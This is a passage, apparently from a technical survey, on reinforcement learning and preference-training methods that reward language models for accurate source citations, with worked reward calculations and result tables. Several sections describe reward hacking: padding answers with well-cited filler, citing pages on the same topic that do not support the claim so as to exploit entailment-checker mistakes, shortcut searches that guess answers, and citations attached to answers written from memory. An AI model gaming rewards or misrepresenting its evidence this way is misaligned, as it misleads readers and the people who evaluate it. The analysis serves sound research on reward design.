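The researchers set all three weights to 0.2. Suppose the question is when the United States broke away from England, and the key facts are two dates, 2 July 1776 and 3 September 1783. A model answers in three sentences. The first states that the US declared independence on 2 July 1776 and cites passages 1 and 2, each of which supports this. The second states that the war went on for several years and cites passage 3, which supports this. The third states that Britain recognised the new country in 1784 and cites passage 4, which does not give that date.

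| Token | What the reward covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket, passage 1 | Relevant citation | +0.2 |
| Closing bracket, passage 2 | Relevant citation | +0.2 |
| End of sentence 1 | Supported | +0.2 |
| Closing bracket, passage 3 | Relevant citation | +0.2 |
| End of sentence 2 | Supported | +0.2 |
| Closing bracket, passage 4 | Irrelevant, since the sentence lacks support | −0.2 |
| End of sentence 3 | Unsupported | −0.2 |
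| End of answer | One key fact found, one missing | 0 |

Under the definitions in the paper's Appendix A, the two supported sentences and the unsupported one together add 0.2 to the reward, the three relevant citations and the irrelevant one together add 0.4, and the key facts add 0. The total is 0.6 before the KL penalty.

Under these weights, a sentence with one citation adds 0.4 to the reward if the passage supports it and subtracts 0.4 if it doesn't, so adding such a sentence raises the expected reward whenever the passage is more likely than not to support it. Supplying a missing key fact also raises the reward by 0.4, by turning a loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.2. A supported sentence that contains nothing of interest therefore raises the reward as much as supplying one of the facts the user asked for. A sentence that supplies a missing fact but cites a passage that doesn't support it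 leaves the reward unchanged.

Because the reward is a sum and not an average, longer answers can also score higher. Huang and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens to keep them concise.

### Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

The researchers used the rewards for reinforcement learning with PPO, with the reward for each token as above, and for *rejection sampling*, which uses the reward to pick training examples. In rejection sampling, the distilled model writes many candidate answers, a program keeps the best, and the model then trains on it as if a person had written it. Best-of-n makes a similar selection for every user's question, whereas rejection sampling does the extra computation during training.

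Huang and colleagues applied the selection sentence by sentence. At each step, the model writes two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers. The program scores the sixteen results on all three rewards and keeps the best eight. It repeats this until the answers are complete, for up to five sentences (or ten items on QAMPARI).

For comparison, they also ran both methods with a single total reward for each answer. Reinforcement learning then put the whole 0.6 on the last token of the example above, and rejection sampling chose among sixteen complete answers. Choosing among complete answers means keeping or rejecting each one as a whole, even if only its third sentence is bad, whereas the sentence-by-sentence search can keep the first two sentences and look for a better third.

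The table gives the share of key facts found (F), citation recall (R) and citation precision (P), all in percent.

| System | ASQA F | ASQA R | ASQA P | ELI5 F | ELI5 R | ELI5 P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 39.96 | 74.72 | 70.97 | 13.47 | 50.94 | 47.58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 34.15 | 14.12 | 15.26 | 7.83 | 14.44 | 8.92 |
| After distillation | 35.56 | 74.80 | 67.99 | 12.03 | 49.69 | 45.71 |
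| + reinforcement learning | 35.99 | 76.30 | 72.38 | 11.60 | 51.29 | 51.09 |
| + rejection sampling | 40.07 | 76.71 | 74.35 | 11.67 | 58.75 | 55.03 |
| + both | 40.05 | 77.83 | 76.33 | 11.54 | 60.86 | 60.23 |
| + both, single total reward | 37.33 | 74.86 | 69.37 | 11.21 | 55.62 | 50.58 |

Distillation raised citation recall on ASQA from 14% to about 75%, and the rewards added three more points. The rewards had a larger effect on ASQA precision, which rose from 67.99% to 76.33%, and on ELI5 citation recall, which rose from 49.69% to 60.86%. The final model cites better than the ChatGPT version it was distilled from. Splitting the reward up also helped, especially with rejection sampling, where selecting sentence by sentence reached a precision of 74.35% on ASQA, compared with 68.48% for selecting among complete answers.

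The share of key facts included in ELI5 answers fell slightly, from 12.03% to 11.54%. The passages the model received contained only about 9% of those facts, so a model that uses only those passages can hardly score well. On QAMPARI, citation recall rose by less than a point, from 18.69% to 19.50%. Huang and colleagues suspect that two datasets with prose answers dominated the training, because a model they trained on QAMPARI alone improved much more.

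Rejection sampling beat reinforcement learning on most measures, as best-of-n did in WebGPT. The comparison is slightly uneven, because rejection sampling used TRUE, which also produced the final scores, while reinforcement learning used a smaller entailment model for its rewards to save time. Training on answers that TRUE scores highly gives a model an advantage when TRUE is also the evaluator. Given ALCE's experiment with four candidates, some of the gain would probably vanish under human raters. Huang and colleagues examined 30 of the final model's answers by hand and still found citation errors, most of them misreadings of the passages.

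The skill carried over to ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model hadn't trained on. The share of supported sentences there rose from 51% after distillation to 66%, while a separate measure of factual accuracy hardly changed.

### Removing one kind of reward

To find out what each reward contributed, Huang and colleagues trained models by rejection sampling with some of the rewards left out. They trained each of these models on only one dataset, so the scores differ from those above.

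| Rewards used | ASQA F | ASQA R | QAMPARI F | QAMPARI R | ELI5 F | ELI5 R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.24 | 77.65 | 17.48 | 20.62 | 11.87 | 61.27 |
| Key facts only | 41.29 | 49.51 | 23.12 | 15.99 | 13.60 | 41.06 |
| Citations only | 39.79 | 79.42 | 12.62 | 20.31 | 11.17 | 62.92 |

Without the citation rewards, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.65% to 49.51%, while precision fell only from 74.96% to 67.54%. The model probably left many sentences uncited, since an uncited sentence lowers recall but isn't counted in precision. Its answers also grew longer, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the model trying to include more of the key facts. It did include the most key facts on all three datasets, so the citation rewards somewhat reduce the number of facts in the answers.

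Without the key-facts reward, the share of facts found on QAMPARI fell from 17.48% to 12.62%. The lists were nearly as long as before, but a smaller share of their items were right. On ASQA, the drop was less than half a point. A sentence that the passages support will often contain the answer to a short factual question anyway. But a list question needs many specific names, and the citation rewards don't reward the model for finding all of them.

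All of this requires reference answers. Datasets such as ASQA come with lists of facts that people compiled, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't. Even where the lists exist, the key-facts reward doesn't depend on where a fact came from, so a model can earn it by stating facts from memory.

### Preference training on the same scores

Reinforcement learning with rewards on individual tokens is complicated to run. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, needs only pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It trains the language model without a separate reward model, by minimising

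$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{preferred}) - g(\text{rejected})\,]\big)$$

Here $g(y) = \log\big(P_{\text{now}}(y) / P_{\text{start}}(y)\big)$ measures how much more probable the answer $y$ has become since DPO began, $\beta$ is a fixed constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that WebGPT's reward model used to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as $g$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $g$ for the rejected one.

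In Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, ALCE's scores decide which bad answers go into the pairs. Their method, Trust-Align, starts from about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents, some of which don't contain the answer. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by stitching together reference facts and citations, and where the documents lacked the answer, the preferred response was a refusal. For the rejected answers, the researchers ran a LLaMA-2 model on the same questions and collected about 41,000 faulty responses. They ranked these by a severity score that includes

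$$0.34 \times (1 - \text{citation precision}) + 0.26 \times (1 - \text{citation recall}) + 0.40 \times (1 - \text{answer correctness})$$

and adds 0.5 for refusing a question that the documents answer, or for answering one that they don't. The worst half supplied about 19,000 training pairs. DPO then learns only which answer of a pair is better and not by how much, so the severity score affects training solely through the choice of examples.

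On ASQA, Trust-Align raised LLaMA-3-8B's citation F1, an average of recall and precision that stays low if either is low, to 88.3%. FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite, reached 66.1% with the same base model. Supervised training without DPO reached 81.0%, and some of the remaining gain came from declining to answer. The trained model attempted 56% of the ASQA questions, although the documents answered 64% of them. When Song and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model attempted every question and its citation F1 dropped to 81.4%. Because it answered fewer questions, the model also found fewer facts, and Trust-Align beat the other methods on ASQA answer correctness for only two of the nine base models. GopherCite's threshold for "I don't know" involves the same trade-off, but Trust-Align trains it into the language model.

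Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, built 95,263 pairs of single statements. A different model, trained to judge relevance and support, labelled the statements in sample answers. A language model then wrote a good version of a statement from suitable documents, and bad versions from irrelevant documents or under instructions to make a particular mistake, such as inventing a fact, mixing up two sources or leaving out a key point. Training averages the DPO loss over the statements of an answer, much as Huang and colleagues divided their reward among sentences. The method had the best citation F1 of the methods Li and colleagues compared on ASQA, ELI5 and StrategyQA.

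### Newer models and other signals

Open models released after LLaMA-2 and the early version of ChatGPT cite better without special training. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a citation F1 on ALCE of 59.7% for Llama-3.1-70B and 62.3% for Mixtral-8x22B, both with prompting alone. These figures cover the whole benchmark, so they can't be compared with the results for separate datasets above. *C²-Cite* (2026), which trains Llama3-8B to cite, still measures citation recall with an entailment model, as ALCE does.

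*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find the paper that a passage of scientific writing cites. The reward depends only on whether the model's final choice matches the paper that the author cited, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each passage. The method needs no entailment model, but it works only where a published author has already supplied the right citation.

Entailment also doesn't capture how people want citations used. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) applied DPO to 1,206 pairs reflecting people's citation choices and reports an average improvement of 5.76% across five models. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that people comparing answers to scientific questions prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them overall. Huang and colleagues' reward gives 0.2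 for every relevant citation, even one that repeats what an earlier citation established, so it encourages more citations, contrary to these preferences.

A language model judge is an obvious alternative to TRUE, but the judges in the comparisons that Hou and colleagues studied had no access to the sources, and some of their preferences about citations were still stronger than people's. Such a judge would reward the appearance of citations, whereas TRUE at least takes the passage as input.

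## Combining citation rewards with rewards for the right answer

A model can pass an entailment check with sentences that don't answer the question, so Huang and colleagues rewarded key facts as well as citations. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use questions with one short, known answer. A program or a judge model compares the final answer with the known one and gives an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the answer is correct.

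An outcome reward is the same for a researched answer and a lucky guess. Suppose a search agent has to name a footballer whose first club plays in a stadium named after a doctor, and who was born in a town whose mayor in 1990 was a former professional cyclist. The agent might look up the stadium, pick a well-known player who started at that club, and never check the birthplace or the mayor. If the name is right, the agent gets the full reward, and training makes the shortcut more likely.

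Developers therefore combine the outcome reward with an attribution reward, either by adding the two or by rewarding citations only when the answer is right. In an experiment that compared these arrangements directly, adding the two rewards did worse than leaving citations out of the reward.

### Adding the rewards together

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, give a model a question with retrieved documents and add up rewards for what it writes. Their method, Ground-GRPO, scores each statement in the answer:

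- A statement that contains a reference answer word for word earns 0.5.
- If an entailment model finds that the cited documents support that statement, it earns another 0.5. If the citation is wrong, it loses 0.5.
- A statement without a reference answer earns nothing, however good its citation.

A correct statement with a bad citation therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong statement. The researchers describe the reward as a sum, but for a single statement it only rewards citations on correct answers. A model can't earn more by adding well-cited but uninteresting sentences, as it could under Huang and colleagues' reward. But the reward also doesn't train the model to cite the explanatory sentences around the answer.

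Training has two stages. The first uses 300 questions that the documents answer. The second uses 3,000 questions, half of which the documents can't answer, and adds a reward for refusing correctly. When the documents lack the answer, a refusal close to the standard wording earns between 0.85 and 1, and an attempt earns nothing for its content. When they contain the answer, attempting the question earns an extra 0.5 and refusing earns nothing. Keeping to the output format earns up to two more points, and a badly formatted answer loses all other rewards.

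Sim and colleagues measured the results with Trust-Score, which some of them had helped develop for Trust-Align. It averages separate scores for correct answers, good citations and appropriate refusals. Ground-GRPO raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points in models that write out their reasoning before answering, and by 7.0 points in ordinary instruction-tuned models. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, citation F1 on ASQA rose from 74.7% to 88.0%. On the same dataset, the Trust-Score of the smaller Qwen3-4B without reasoning fell from 58.2 to 55.5.

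The study didn't train a model with a reward for correct answers alone, so we can't tell from it how much the citation reward contributed overall. The closest experiment removed only the 0.5 penalty for wrong citations. Without the penalty, both Qwen3 models attempted nearly every question. Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI dropped from 67.96 to 22.78, exactly the score of a model that never refuses. Qwen3-4B, however, answered slightly better without the penalty. The penalty may have encouraged refusals by lowering the expected reward for answering, but the researchers didn't test this.

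Trust-Align's supervised and preference training, which used about 27,000 examples, produced better instruction-tuned models than Ground-GRPO alone. Running Ground-GRPO after this training raised Trust-Score on ELI5 by about four points but lowered it on QAMPARI by seven to ten. Sim and colleagues suspect that the strict reward made models cautious, leading them to list only one or two safe items when the documents contained more.

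The trained models also sometimes contradicted their own reasoning. Asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model settled on Josef Bican, with 805 goals, and named its sources, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer in the search results. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that implies the final decision to answer or refuse. Consistency improved by 8% on average, but Trust-Score fell by 1.2%.

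*Effective and Transparent RAG* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ARENA, which also adds its rewards together and gives a large bonus for getting everything right. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) The model lists the numbers of the passages it considers useful, writes an analysis, and gives a short answer. The questions come from three datasets that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The datasets record which paragraphs are necessary, so a program can check the model's list without an entailment model.

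| A correctly formatted response | Format | Answer | Passages | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, exactly the right passages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Right answer, some of the right passages | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Right answer, none of the right passages | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, exactly the right passages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, none of the right passages | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

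With or without the bonus, a right answer with useless passages earns the same as a wrong answer with perfect ones, but the bonus reduces both to a small fraction of what a response earns for getting everything right. If four responses to a question earn 13, 2.5, 2 and 1, GRPO's formula gives them scores of about 1.7, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.7. Training then makes the response that earned 2.5 less likely, although its answer is right and it missed only part of the evidence.

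Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,000 questions. Their model matched the reference answer exactly on 62.8% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 53.4% for a model trained with GRPO and rewarded only for format and correct answers. The scores were 66.0% and 62.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 40.0% and 33.2% on MuSiQue. But the comparison model also used a simpler output format and a different KL penalty, so the gains may not all come from the reward for passages.

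One of the examples that Ren and colleagues present as a success shows a limit of this reward. The question asks for the party of the secretary of commerce and housing under the 42nd governor of Kansas. Passage 6 identifies the governor as Joan Finney. Passage 8 describes Bob Knight as a Republican mayor who held the post under Finney, a Democrat. ARENA listed passages 6 and 8 and correctly answered "Republican". But in its analysis it argued that Knight must be a Republican because a Democratic governor appointed him, which does not follow. The reward does not penalize this error because it depends on the passage numbers and the answer, and the analysis only has to be present.

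### Rewarding citations only when the answer is right

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, train agents on questions like the one about the footballer, which take many searches to answer. The agents can search the web, open a page, and look for a keyword on it. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, which the researchers call rubrics, and lists the unknown people, places and things that the agent has to identify. The footballer question has four unknowns (the footballer, the town, the mayor and the club) and would give five rubrics:

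1. The footballer was born in the town.
2. The mayor held office in the town in 1990.
3. The mayor had been a professional cyclist.
4. The club was the footballer's first.
5. The club's stadium is named after a doctor.

After the agent answers, a judge model checks whether the response names every unknown in a rubric. If so, the judge checks whether the cited pages support the completed statement. A program then keeps only the supported rubrics that connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported rubrics. The share of rubrics that remains is the citation-aware rubric score (CaRR).

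Suppose the agent names all four unknowns and cites pages that support every rubric except the first, the footballer's birthplace. The rubrics about the mayor and the town connect to each other but not to the footballer, so they don't count. The agent gets credit only for the two rubrics about the club, so it scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4.

C-GRPO, the training method, combines this score with the outcome reward:

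$$R = (1 - \alpha) \cdot R_0 + \alpha \cdot R_0 \cdot \hat{R}_r$$

$R_0$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric score divided by the highest rubric score among the eight attempts at the same question. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.3. If the best attempt scored 0.8, the agent's 0.4 becomes 0.5, and a right answer earns

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

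The outcome reward $R_0$ multiplies both terms, so a wrong answer earns 0 however well the agent cites evidence for it. A right answer with no supported rubrics still earns 0.7.

The rubric score is closer to citation recall than to citation precision. The judge reads the text of all the cited pages together, so the score doesn't depend on which sentence a citation is attached to, and citing a page that supports nothing doesn't lower the score. Zhang and colleagues capped the number of cited pages at 20 to stop agents from padding their answers with citations. They checked the judge by hand on ten of the agents' attempts, and its verdicts matched theirs on 95.1% of the 164 rubrics.

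They trained two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, first with supervised training on example searches by a stronger model and then on 2,234 synthetic questions. They tested the models on four benchmarks of hard questions that require browsing: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DS and GAIA. With a context limit of 128,000 tokens, C-GRPO beat GRPO with only the outcome reward by an average of 8.0 points for the small model and 6.0 for the large one. With 64,000 tokens, the limit during training, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6.

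Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained on outcomes alone made fewer tool calls as training went on and often settled on an answer after checking only the last few parts of a question. Agents trained with C-GRPO made more calls after an initial dip. The researchers also compared the large models on BrowseComp questions that all of them had answered correctly, which had about ten rubrics each on average. The agent trained on outcomes alone cited 3.5 pages and had 4.0 rubrics that were supported and connected to the answer, compared with 4.3 pages and 5.2 rubrics for the C-GRPO agent. The citation reward therefore increased the evidence behind correct answers, but the C-GRPO agent still documented only about half of what the questions asked for.

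### What happens when wrong answers also earn citation rewards

Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model with the rubric reward added to every attempt, right or wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent with 128,000 tokens.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
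| Rubric reward for right answers only | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Rubric reward for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Rewarding citations on wrong answers gave the lowest scores on all four benchmarks, below supervised training alone. This happens because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose four attempts at a question all fail. One gives a wrong answer with excellent citations, and the other three reach the length limit and get no reward. If the citation reward is added to the reward for correctness, the four attempts receive 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO's formula gives the wrong answer a score of 1.73. In another group, one right and fully cited answer receives 1 and the others receive 0. The right answer's score is also 1.73, because the formula divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Training therefore reinforces the well-cited wrong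 answer as strongly as the right one.

Zhang and colleagues note that groups with few right answers are common early in training, when many attempts also exceed the length limit. With the gate, every attempt in a group with no right answers gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. This wastes attempts on hard questions, including those in which the model searched well but made a mistake at the end.

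E-GRPO, an earlier method, tries to use such attempts by giving wrong answers some reward for the hidden people and places that the agent found along the way. It doesn't use citations, but it also rewards partial success. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the large model scored slightly lower with E-GRPO than with the outcome reward alone on both BrowseComp benchmarks, and about four points higher on xbench-DS and GAIA.

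The weight on citations also matters. For the small model, $\alpha = 0.1$ gave little improvement over the outcome reward alone on the two BrowseComp benchmarks, and $\alpha = 0.5$ was worse than 0.3 on all four benchmarks. The researchers compared these values on the same benchmarks used for their main results, which may make 0.3 look somewhat better than it would on new questions. Removing the check that rubrics connect to the answer lowered scores by two to seven points, because the agents learned to collect supported facts unrelated to their answer.

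### An independent test of C-GRPO

Nearly all of these results come from the teams that designed the methods. C-GRPO is an exception, because Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained it in *STAMP* as a baseline for their own method. They started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but used their own supervised training, questions and judge. Both sets of figures below are percent accuracy with 128,000 tokens.

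| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, supervised only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 |
| Original experiment, outcome reward only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 |
| Original experiment, C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 |
| Rerun, supervised only | 11.1 | 20.4 | 57.0 |
| Rerun, outcome reward only | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 |
| Rerun, C-GRPO | 18.3 | 31.1 | 69.0 |

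In the rerun, C-GRPO did no better than the outcome reward alone, scoring 23.6 against 24.1 across the three benchmarks combined. E-GRPO scored 20.9.

The training questions may explain part of the difference. In the rerun, 40% of the questions had only one hidden person, place or thing, which leaves little room for shortcuts that a rubric could catch. The outcome reward also worked much better in the rerun, improving on supervised training by more than eight points overall. In the original experiment, it made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. The rerun would therefore have left the citation reward fewer faults to correct. But Xu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method against their own, and researchers usually put less effort into tuning a baseline. Together, the two experiments suggest that the benefit of a gated citation reward depends heavily on the training data.

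### Crediting the search that found the source

GRPO gives each attempt one score and applies it to every step the agent took, though most steps contribute little. Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of the steps in successful attempts turned up none of the evidence the question required, while 7.0% of the steps in failed attempts turned up some. Their method, STAMP, uses citations to work out which steps deserve more credit.

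Each training question comes with a list of the hidden entities and relations that an agent has to discover. When an attempt ends, a judge model checks which of them the cited pages support. Each supported item is worth 0.03, divided equally among the pages that support it. The credit for a page goes to the step where its address first appeared, typically the search that returned it, and no step can collect more than 0.10. If $A$ is the attempt's score from GRPO and $c$ is a step's credit, the step's new score is

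$$A' = A\,(1 + \text{sign}(A) \cdot c)$$

where $\text{sign}(A)$ is 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one.

Suppose a successful attempt has a score of 1.5, and its third search returned the only page that confirms two of the items. That search has a credit of 0.06, which raises its score by 6% to 1.59, while the other steps keep 1.5. In a failed attempt with a score of −1, the same search would get −0.94, so training would still discourage it, but slightly less than the other steps. Because the credit can't turn a negative score into a positive one, good citations can't make a wrong answer look successful. Pages the agent found but didn't cite earn no credit.

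Adding STAMP to the outcome reward raised accuracy from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on BrowseComp-ZH, and from 70% to 73% on xbench-DS. Adding STAMP to C-GRPO raised overall accuracy from 23.6% to 26.0%, slightly below the 26.7% from combining STAMP with only the outcome reward.

These gains are surprisingly large for a method that changes the score of about one step in ten, by at most 10%. They also depend on the settings. Training without STAMP reached 18.9% accuracy on BrowseComp, and only one of the four alternative settings the researchers tried, a value of 0.05 per item, beat that. Accuracy was lower with a cap of 0.05 or 0.15, and it fell to 17.8% with a value of 0.01 per item. Such a small credit should leave training almost unchanged, so this drop suggests that chance alone can move these results by a point or so. STAMP's gain of 2.0 points on BrowseComp isn't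 much larger than that, but its gain on BrowseComp-ZH is.

The judge's quality matters too. When a program checked only whether the names and keywords appeared on the page, BrowseComp accuracy was 15.6%.

### Finding the source as the whole task

In *ATTRICITE*, the model has to find the paper that an author cited, so the outcome reward and the citation reward are the same. The model searches for the paper in Semantic Scholar, a scholarly index.

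After training on 350 passages, Qwen3-4B found the cited paper for 59.8% of 299 test passages, up from 49.4%. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The cited paper appeared among the search results in 68.1% of attempts, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. All the training passages came from computer science, but accuracy on biomedical papers also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger open model without this training, reached 72.0% on the computer science passages. The study doesn't compare reinforcement learning with imitating successful searches, so it is unclear whether the reward was necessary.

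The reward is hard to trick because the model can only choose a paper that its searches returned. But it measures whether the model chose the paper the author cited, not whether that paper supports the passage. If an author cites a paper that doesn't support the passage, the model earns 1 for choosing it and 0 for choosing another paper that supports the passage better. The researchers leave checking whether the source supports the claim to a separate, later step.

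### Questions without a known answer

People also ask research assistants questions with no single right answer, such as whether a town should replace its buses with electric ones. C-GRPO can't train on these because $R_0$ requires a known answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics also depend on the structure of their synthetic questions and may not suit questions whose requirements are unstated.

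They argue that the training carries over to report writing anyway. On DeepResearch Bench, their large model scored 42.0 with C-GRPO and 39.3 with the outcome reward alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports on comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. None of these grades depends directly on whether the cited pages support the report, so the higher score is little evidence of better citations.

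Other researchers check answers against a reference text instead of a known answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, have a judge model split a long answer into separate claims and check each one against the reference. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the reference supports every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for containing little information. The model being trained doesn't have to cite anything.

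Under this reward, a bare answer with no unsupported claims earns 0.8, while a detailed answer with one unsupported claim earns nothing. Qwen3-4B learned to make fewer claims. On a test where the model answers from a long document, its average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.5, and the share of its answers with every claim supported rose from 47% to 82%.

In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) present RioRAG, which aims to let a program check how much information an answer contains. It verifies answers by "nuggets", or individual pieces of information, and compares several sources. Because it scores these pieces separately, a fairly good answer can earn a higher reward than a bad one, where an all-or-nothing reward would give both zero. The researchers report better factual recall and faithfulness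 on two benchmarks, LongFact and RAGChecker. DR Tulu, a 2025 system for writing research reports, is also trained on rubrics, which are revised during training by contrasting several attempts at the same question.

Some of this research comes from companies that build their own language models. C-GRPO has a co-author at Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, STAMP comes largely from Baidu, and Xiaomi took part in the work on supported claims. C-GRPO and STAMP were tested on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, so the results don't show whether Zhipu or Baidu train their own research agents with citation rewards. Zhang and colleagues' comparison gives only a score for OpenAI's research agent, 46.5 on DeepResearch Bench, and doesn't show what rewards it was trained with.

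## Citing sources that do not support the claim

Under C-GRPO, an agent loses no reward by citing a page that supports none of its claims. A model can also earn other attribution rewards by citing a source that is on the same subject as the claim but does not support it. For example, it might cite a town pool's ticket price page for a claim about the pool's length. A reader who sees a link to the pool's own website will probably assume that the page gives the length.

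Models cited sources that did not support their claims before anyone rewarded them for citing, so finding this mistake in a trained model doesn't show that the reward caused it. To show that, researchers need to compare the model before and after training, or compare it with a second model trained with a different reward.

### How a source on the same subject earns a reward

Suppose a user asks how long the pool is, and none of the retrieved pages gives the length. The language model samples eight answers for GRPO to compare, each stating a length from memory and citing one of the pages. If the entailment model checked citations perfectly, all eight would get the same reward and the language model would learn nothing from them. If it wrongly accepts one such citation in ten, the chance that it accepts at least one of the eight is about 57%. If exactly one answer passes and gets a reward of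 1 while the others get 0, GRPO's formula gives it a score of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training then makes the language model more likely to cite that page and to use the wording that the entailment model accepted.

Pages that share many words with the claim are presumably the most likely to pass. A page might mention "the 25-metre corridor between the town pool and the gym", which has most of the claim's words but doesn't give the pool's length. Gao and colleagues' experiment with four candidate answers showed that selection can exploit the mistakes entailment models make.

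People can tell when evidence doesn't support a claim if the evidence is in front of them. GopherCite's raters rejected nearly all the correct answers that came with a random sentence from the right article. But each rater was reading one short quotation under firm instructions, which is very different from glancing at a row of links.

If a sentence cites three passages and the checker reads them as one text, the sentence passes even if only one of them supports it, and the reader has to work out which. Testing each passage separately would catch the two that don't, but it would also fail sentences that need two passages together, like the one about George Harrison's age.

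Some rewards don't depend on what the passages contain. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes the usual rule-based citation reward as the share of the necessary documents whose markers, such as "[doc 3]", appear in the answer. This rewards only recall, so if a question comes with twenty documents and needs two of them, an answer that cites all twenty earns the full reward.

### What an extra citation costs

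The American independence example shows how much a precision term changes the reward. Its second sentence states that the war went on for several years and cites passage 3, which supports this. The table shows the sentence's reward with different citations when every weight is 0.2, assuming the entailment model judges correctly.

| Citations on the sentence | Recall reward only | Recall and precision rewards |
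|---|---|---|
| Passage 3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Passage 3 and a passage on the soldiers' uniforms | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Passage 3 and another passage that gives the war's length | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Only the passage on uniforms | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| None | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With the recall reward alone, citing the passage on uniforms carries no penalty. The precision term adds a penalty of 0.2. But citing a second passage with the same information as passage 3 adds another 0.2 to the reward, because ALCE's test accepts any citation that supports the sentence by itself. A model can therefore still raise its reward by citing every passage that repeats the point, even when the repetition doesn't help the reader.

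The precision term also leaves the model some reason to cite in bulk when it is unsure. Suppose that only one of three passages supports a sentence, and the model can't tell which. Citing one at random earns 0.4 a third of the time and −0.4 otherwise, an average of about −0.13. Citing all three earns a total of 0, made up of 0.2 for the sentence, 0.2 for the right passage and −0.2 for each of the other two. That is better than guessing or citing nothing, but no better than dropping the sentence. Under the recall reward alone, citing all three would earn 0.2.

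Both rewards come from the same entailment model, so the precision term can't correct that model's mistakes. If the model wrongly accepts two on-topic passages together as support for a sentence, but accepts neither alone, ALCE's definition counts both as relevant, because removing either one would make the sentence fail. The sentence then earns 0.6, the most it can get with two citations.

A model may or may not learn to act on these incentives during training. Huang and colleagues removed the recall and precision rewards together, so their experiments don't show whether a model trained on recall alone would pad its answers.

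### Errors that survive training

Huang and colleagues did look at what went wrong in their best model, which they had trained with both rewards. They read 30 of its answers, ten from each dataset, and sorted the citation errors into three groups:

- *Misread sources, 63.16%.* Most of these distorted what a single passage stated. The rest combined several passages wrongly, for example by inventing a relation between two people.
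- *Redundant citations, 31.58%.* These cited passages that were irrelevant to the answer. In some cases none of the retrieved passages was any use, and the model answered from memory but attached citations anyway.
- *Confused passage numbers, 5.26%.* The model paraphrased one passage correctly and gave the number of another.

The percentages are consistent with a total of only 19 errors (12, 6 and 1), so a single error more or less would move each figure by several points. They are a rough guide to the kinds of error and can't establish how common each kind is.

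The redundant citations are the clearest case of citing by topic. They were common on ASQA and ELI5 but less so on QAMPARI, where the instructions asked for one citation per item. The model had probably picked up the habit before the reward was introduced, when it learned to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. The reward should have discouraged it wherever TRUE judged correctly, because an unsupported sentence loses 0.2 with no citation and 0.4 with an irrelevant one.

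Citation precision rose during training with the rewards, which suggests that the rewards reduced irrelevant citations but did not eliminate them. However, the improvement was measured only with TRUE, and the researchers do not report a similar reading of answers generated before this training.

### Training among distractors

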